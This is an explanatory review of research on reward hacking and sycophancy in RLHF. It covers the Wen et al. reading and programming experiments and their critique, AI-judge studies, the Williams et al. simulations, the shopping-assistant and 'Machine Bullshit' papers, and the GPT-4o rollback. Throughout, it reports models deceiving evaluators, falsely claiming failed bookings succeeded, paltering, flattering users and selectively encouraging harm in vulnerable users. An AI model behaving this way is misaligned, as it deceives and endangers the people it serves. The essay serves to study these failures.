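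The reward model in the reading experiment did not have the story, which weakens the claim that the experiment used a standard reward. Chatbot Arena users who ask about a document normally supply it, and their preference between two answers can depend on its contents. A reward model trained on such preferences may inherit the users' mistakes, but withholding the document adds a different and larger source of error. The comparison run does not remove this worry for the reading task, because it rewarded correctness directly instead of using that reward model.

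### What happened when the critics restored it

Chandna and colleagues then reran the reading task with the general reward model and made three changes:

1. Both the policy and the reward model received the full story.
2. Llama 3.1 8B replaced Llama 2 7B, whose context window was too short for many of the stories.
3. The policy had to reason before answering, where the original had asked for the answer first, and the reward model got new instructions. The new prompts also described a system for marking whether each quotation matched the story word for word.

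With all three changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during reinforcement learning, and the reward rose too. In the original experiment, accuracy had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

The critics also ran a version that kept the new model and prompts but left out the same story text as the original experiment. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which is strong evidence that the lack of information had prevented the policy from learning to answer correctly. But the original reward hacking did not return, so this run does not support the critics' summary, which attributes the reward hacking "entirely" to the missing text. The new model or the new prompts must have mattered as well, and the critics did not test these separately. They take the result as a sign that the original finding is fragile, since a modest change of model or prompt removed it.

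The critics also defined reward hacking narrowly, requiring the reward to rise while accuracy fell. A policy whose reward rises while its accuracy stays near chance would not count, even though its wrong answers might have become more convincing. Only human judges could determine whether they had, and the critics used none. They reasonably argue that a policy must exploit its reward model before it can exploit people in the same way, but the rerun cannot show what would have happened to the false positive rate.

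The rerun covered one of the three settings. Chandna and colleagues expect the task-specific reward model to have the same problem, since it was not given the story even during its own training, but they did not retrain it. Each run took about three days on eight high-end graphics processors, and their academic budget was limited. In a revised version in the ICLR 2026 blog-post track, they describe the experimental evidence as "only partial" and argue that the bugs alone are enough to threaten Wen et al.'s conclusions.

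### The reply

The LessWrong post includes a response from Wen's team, who stand by their claim. They say they designed the experiment around flawed supervision, and describe the work as a "model organism", a system built to exhibit a problem so that researchers can study it. They did not prompt the models to deceive, train them on deceptive examples or explicitly reward deception. They argue that a reward can be exploitable without anyone intending the model to mislead people, and that their reward models differed enough from real evaluators to call the effect on people unintended.

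Wen and colleagues reply that truncation is common in popular training software, and that while the leading companies can probably afford to train on long texts, many others can't. They withheld the story from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long document, as in earlier research where judges had less information than the model they were judging. Chandna and colleagues object that those judges had help, such as an opposing debater or a tool that verified quotations.

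The reply is persuasive about intention, since nothing in the reward was designed to elicit deception and the evaluators' mistakes were real, but it is less persuasive about realism. The paper had described its training as a "standard RLHF pipeline" and contrasted it with earlier work that relied on unusual engineering, whereas a model organism can be unusual. Withholding a document may be a fair way to simulate a hurried rater, but the truncation also kept the policy from finding the right answer, which doesn't correspond to any human weakness.

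### The programming result

The objections to the programming experiment are weaker. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that the token limit may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read programs, and that the incomplete descriptions may have encouraged complicated ones. But they would be somewhat surprised if these issues explained most of the effect, and they did not rerun the training.

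The comparison run also counts against that explanation. If the model trained on true correctness worked under the same limits, which seems likely, then the limits alone did not make wrong programs much more convincing. Most of that effect came from the two-test reward. Training on a shallow check produced wrong programs that also passed the shallow checks written by human judges, who knew Python, had ten minutes and were paid more for correct judgments.

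This finding is narrower than the claim in the paper's title. The reward was a rule modelled on how people test programs, so no reward model learned a mistake from human ratings. The experiment supports the last two steps of the argument, in which a policy exploits a flawed reward and people are then fooled more often. The reading experiments were supposed to provide evidence for the step before these, in which a reward model picks up the raters' errors, but the missing story makes them hard to interpret. They still show that a policy trained without the information it needs can fool people. It is unknown how much of the 24-point rise in false positives would remain with full stories.

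### Later experiments with AI judges

No one appears to have repeated the human study with its problems fixed. Two 2026 experiments replaced the human rater with an AI judge that saw the whole question, so they can at least test whether reward hacking occurs only when the judge lacks information.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had Qwen3 models answer school maths problems, judge their own answers without a reference solution and train on those judgements. The judge's approval rate rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. The share of wrong answers it approved rose from 65% to 91%. Approval did not become inflated when Zhou rewarded correct answers instead. Judges that had played no part in training also accepted more of the wrong answers, with a Llama model's acceptance rate rising from 48% to 57% and a Gemma model's from 76% to 92%. Wen and colleagues'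 experiment similarly used a reward model in training and human evaluators afterwards, although language models may share blind spots that people lack.

Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by preventing the policy from reasoning step by step. When the policy could reason step by step, its accuracy started at 76% to 88%, and the gap between approval and accuracy after training shrank to between 9 and 13 points. The gap cannot be larger than the share of answers that are wrong, so a policy that is usually right can mislead raters only rarely. The same limit may help explain why the results of the critics' rerun differed so much from the original, since the full stories let the policy find the right answer more often.

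A policy that is becoming more accurate may still start to exploit its judge later in training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style maths, with the weaker Flash Lite as judge. Accuracy rose from below 67% to about 73%, then fell while the reward kept rising and the judge became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Adding a critic for each solution largely prevented the decline, provided the criticisms were short, because longer ones let the critic exploit the judge instead. The rise in accuracy in Chandna and colleagues' rerun therefore shows that the policy was learning the task until training stopped, but not that longer training would have been safe.

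## Training on users' approval: simulations and the GPT-4o update

Wen and colleagues hired their judges, whereas this section covers training on ratings from a model's own users. Testing this on real people would be expensive and sometimes unethical, so researchers have mostly used language models to play the users. The main evidence from real users is a ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025.

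### Four simulated settings

Williams and colleagues started with Llama 3 8B Instruct, which had already gone through safety training, and placed it in four settings:

- In therapy-talk, users describe a temptation, such as drugs, gambling or theft, and want encouragement.
- In booking-assistance, users ask for a flight, hotel, table or ticket. The booking tool fails, but users can't see the error.
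- In action-advice, users are unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking.
- In political-questions, users reveal their own opinion while asking for the model's.

Another language model played each user and rated the replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the model on both groups with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a method that needs only single answers marked good or bad. They then collected new conversations and repeated the process.

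Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. In therapy-talk, the model told a pharmacist with a gambling problem that selling medication from work was a clever plan. When a booking failed in booking-assistance, the model claimed it had succeeded, ignored the failure, or tried to talk the user out of the trip. In action-advice, it left out the risks. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became more harmful.

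The starting model had rarely behaved this way, except in some action-advice conversations and in its tendency to agree with users about politics, so the training clearly caused most of the change. But Williams and colleagues had designed the feedback to be exploitable. In the action-advice conversations, for example, users who took the harmful action always enjoyed it and then rated the model more highly, which the researchers admit is unrealistic.

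### Targeting a small minority

Few people would reward a therapist for recommending drugs, so Williams and colleagues divided the therapy-talk users into "gameable" ones, who rewarded encouragement, and others, who rewarded sound advice. The model also received notes about each user, like those a chatbot's memory feature might store. The notes described gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

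Even when only 2% of users would approve of the model encouraging harmful behaviour, it learned to do so with that group while advising everyone else appropriately. This strategy earns the most reward because encouraging everyone would lose the approval of the other 98%.

The notes made gameable users easy to identify, so the researchers also tried weaker clues. When the only difference was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, the model learned to tell them apart by colour preference. When both groups began their conversations identically, the model had to rely on later messages, and it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others. Gameable users made up half the population in these tests, so the results do not show whether a model could learn to use such faint clues if only 2% of users were gameable.

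Targeted behaviour is also hard to detect with standard tests. Models trained only on gameable users often scored about the same as the starting model on Sharma and colleagues' sycophancy tests and on a toxicity benchmark. When 2% of users were gameable, the scores did not differ. A good benchmark score is therefore weak evidence of how a model treats the few users it has learned to exploit.

### Safety data and filters

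Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to mix standard safety data, including HH-RLHF, into the training set, where it made up as much as 75% of the examples. This reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly but improved the benchmark scores, so a developer who relied on those scores might have thought the problem was solved.

The second was to have GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but none of the four versions tested was clearly best. In booking-assistance, the model stopped lying about successful bookings and steered users away from booking instead. The filter let many of these conversations through, although its instructions explained that users couldn't see the tool's errors and that hiding them was deceptive. In therapy-talk, the filter removed most of the plainly harmful conversations, but the model learned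 to give harmful advice from the borderline ones that remained.

### A shopping assistant

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied a more ordinary task. A customer who needs a particular feature, such as 8K resolution on a television, chooses one of three products or none. The assistant sees a table of features that the customer cannot see. Llama 3.1 70B played the customer and chose the more satisfying of two conversations. The researchers trained Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B on 10,000 of these choices. They call the procedure RLHF, but the training used no human feedback.

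The researchers scored each outcome by how well it served the customer. Buying a product without the required feature scored −1, buying nothing scored 0, and buying a suitable product scored up to 1, depending on price. As training continued, customer satisfaction rose while the average score fell below zero, so customers would, on average, have done better to buy nothing.

In a second version, the simulated customer learned whether the product had the feature before giving feedback. Satisfaction and purchase scores then rose together. The two versions differed mainly in what the customer knew when giving feedback, so this is good evidence that rating too early caused the decline.

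A follow-up paper, *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), measured how often the assistants claimed that the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted. The table gives the percentage of answers that made this claim.

| Model | Information given to the assistant | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Llama 3 8B | Feature present | 87.5 | 97.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | Not specified | 20.9 | 84.5 |
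| Llama 3 8B | Feature missing | 11.8 | 67.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | Feature present | 76.5 | 94.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | Not specified | 22.3 | 79.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | Feature missing | 18.8 | 70.9 |

The assistants also paltered more often, which means they misled people with true statements. One customer needed a vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter, which traps fine dust. The trained assistant recommended the cheapest model, saying it "may meet your requirement", although the table did not specify its filter. It mentioned a slightly more expensive model without saying that this one had a HEPA filter.

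### Mistaken or indifferent to the truth

An assistant that makes a false claim may simply be mistaken. Liang and colleagues wanted to distinguish this from what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, speech produced without regard for whether it is true. They asked the model a separate yes-or-no question about whether the product had the feature, and took the probability it gave to "yes" as its belief, p. They then recorded what it had told the customer, y, as 1 if it claimed the feature was present and 0 if it claimed the feature was absent. Their Bullshit Index is

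BI = 1 − |r(p, y)|

where r is the correlation between belief and claim across many products.

Suppose a model's belief is 0.9 for half the products and 0.1 for the other half. If it claims the feature for the first half and denies it for the second, r is 1 and the index is 0. An honest model therefore scores low even if its beliefs are wrong. A consistent liar reverses every claim, so the index is still 0 but r is −1, and the sign of r separates liars from honest models. If the model claims the feature 90% of the time whatever it believes, r is 0 and the index is 1.

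The index rose by 0.285 after training. Liang and colleagues conclude that the assistant had mainly become less committed to reporting the truth, rather than more confused about it, but they acknowledge that the probability of a one-word answer may not fully capture what a model believes. Their question also had no "unknown" option, so a model without the relevant information still had to choose yes or no. The 67.9% figure is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on measuring belief. The assistant's instructions stated that the feature was missing, and the assistant usually claimed otherwise.

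### What human participants showed

*Machine Bullshit* used an AI judge to label paltering and other misleading language, and used people only to help check the judge. Of the 1,500 participants, 1,200 labelled answers independently, and 300 read the judge's reasoning and then said whether they agreed with it. The 1,200 independent labellers often disagreed with one another, but the judge matched their majority verdict in 70% to 90% of cases, depending on the type of misleading language.

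*RLHS* included a more direct test, in which 200 people shopped with the help of prewritten answers from one of two trained assistants. With the assistant trained on immediate feedback, the regret rate was 64% and the average purchase score was −0.16. With the assistant trained on feedback given after the outcome, the regret rate was 23% and the average score was 0.43. The test shows that the timing of feedback matters to real customers. It does not show that training on immediate feedback left them worse off than the untrained model would have, because Liang and colleagues did not include that model.

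Before participants learned the outcome, they rated the two assistants almost equally, at 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5, so they neither penalised the misleading assistant nor clearly rewarded it. It is therefore uncertain whether real customers' ratings would have pushed the assistant towards false claims as strongly as the simulated ratings did.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week, on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that this behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

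OpenAI combines several reward signals in reinforcement learning, and for this update it added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Its earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and described the resulting answers as "overly supportive but disingenuous".

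A small calculation shows how an added signal could have this effect. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer half a point above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer one point higher. Flattery gets the higher total as soon as the thumbs signal has more than half the weight of the primary one. (These numbers are only an illustration, since OpenAI did not publish its weights.)

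Before release, OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and launched the update because users had responded well. The measures in its user trials normally include thumbs-up ratings, so a model that had learned to win such ratings would tend to do well in these trials even if its answers had not improved.

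OpenAI's diagnosis of its own model is plausible, but neither post reports a controlled comparison that tests it. The update also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data, and OpenAI says only, as an "early assessment", that each change may have contributed. To isolate the effect of the thumbs signal, OpenAI would have had to train a version of the update without it and compare the two. The posts also give no measurement of sycophancy before and after the update. It is unclear how new the use of ratings was. In the first post, OpenAI describes thumbs feedback as part of how it teaches its models, but in the second it describes the reward signal based on that feedback as an addition.

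### Figures from other developers

xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) documents a similar change in behaviour, but not its cause. On Sharma and colleagues' test, in which a user suggests a wrong answer, the sycophancy rate rose from 7% for Grok 4 to 19% for the version of Grok 4.1 that reasons before answering and 23% for the version that does not. On MASK, a test that pressures models to contradict their own beliefs, the rate of dishonesty rose from 43% to 49% and 46%. Both rates rose even though xAI had trained Grok 4.1 to be honest and less sycophantic.

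Grok 4.1's training included human feedback, but also tasks with checkable answers and grading by AI models. xAI said in its launch announcement, quoted in OODA Loop's *Grok 4.1*, that it used AI models as reward models to improve style, personality and helpfulness. The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy* suggested that the sycophancy was linked to the model's greater empathy, but xAI gave no explanation. Human ratings may have contributed, but these figures can't separate their effect from that of the AI graders.

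More recent models can score very low on sycophancy tests. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) describes reducing the reward during training when an AI judge finds harmful tendencies, including sycophancy. The *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (August 2026) reports sycophancy rates of 0.01% for Grok 4.5 and 0.04% for Grok 4.6, and dishonesty rates of 0.67% and 1.90%, respectively. These figures are not comparable with Grok 4.1's, because xAI used an internal sycophancy test and stopped counting obvious role-play as lying. Grok 4.6's training used both human and synthetic rewards, so a model trained partly on human feedback can still score very low on this kind of sycophancy test.

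Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 was much less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, but slightly more prone to "wet blanket" responses, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. A test that only measures excessive agreement would not detect these responses.

### From users to paid annotators

A model usually has no information about the annotator who will grade it. Williams and colleagues point out that it can therefore exploit only weaknesses that are common among annotators. A reply that pleased 2% of annotators and appalled the rest would score badly, so the finding about vulnerable minorities does not directly apply to annotator feedback. Annotators who talk to the model themselves, as they did for HH-RLHF, are an exception, because their messages can reveal something about them.

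The booking and shopping experiments are more relevant to annotators, who may also be unable to see a failed tool call or a table of product features. But a company can give its annotators the tool's log or the table and instruct them to put accuracy before pleasantness. The simulations show what a model can learn from ratings with a particular flaw, but not how often paid annotators' ratings have that flaw, because language models supplied the ratings.

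The GPT-4o case is even weaker evidence about annotators, because the signal suspected of causing the sycophancy came from users. OpenAI doesn't explain in either post what its primary reward signal consisted of. If that signal relied on annotators' judgements, OpenAI's account implies that those judgements had been helping to restrain sycophancy.
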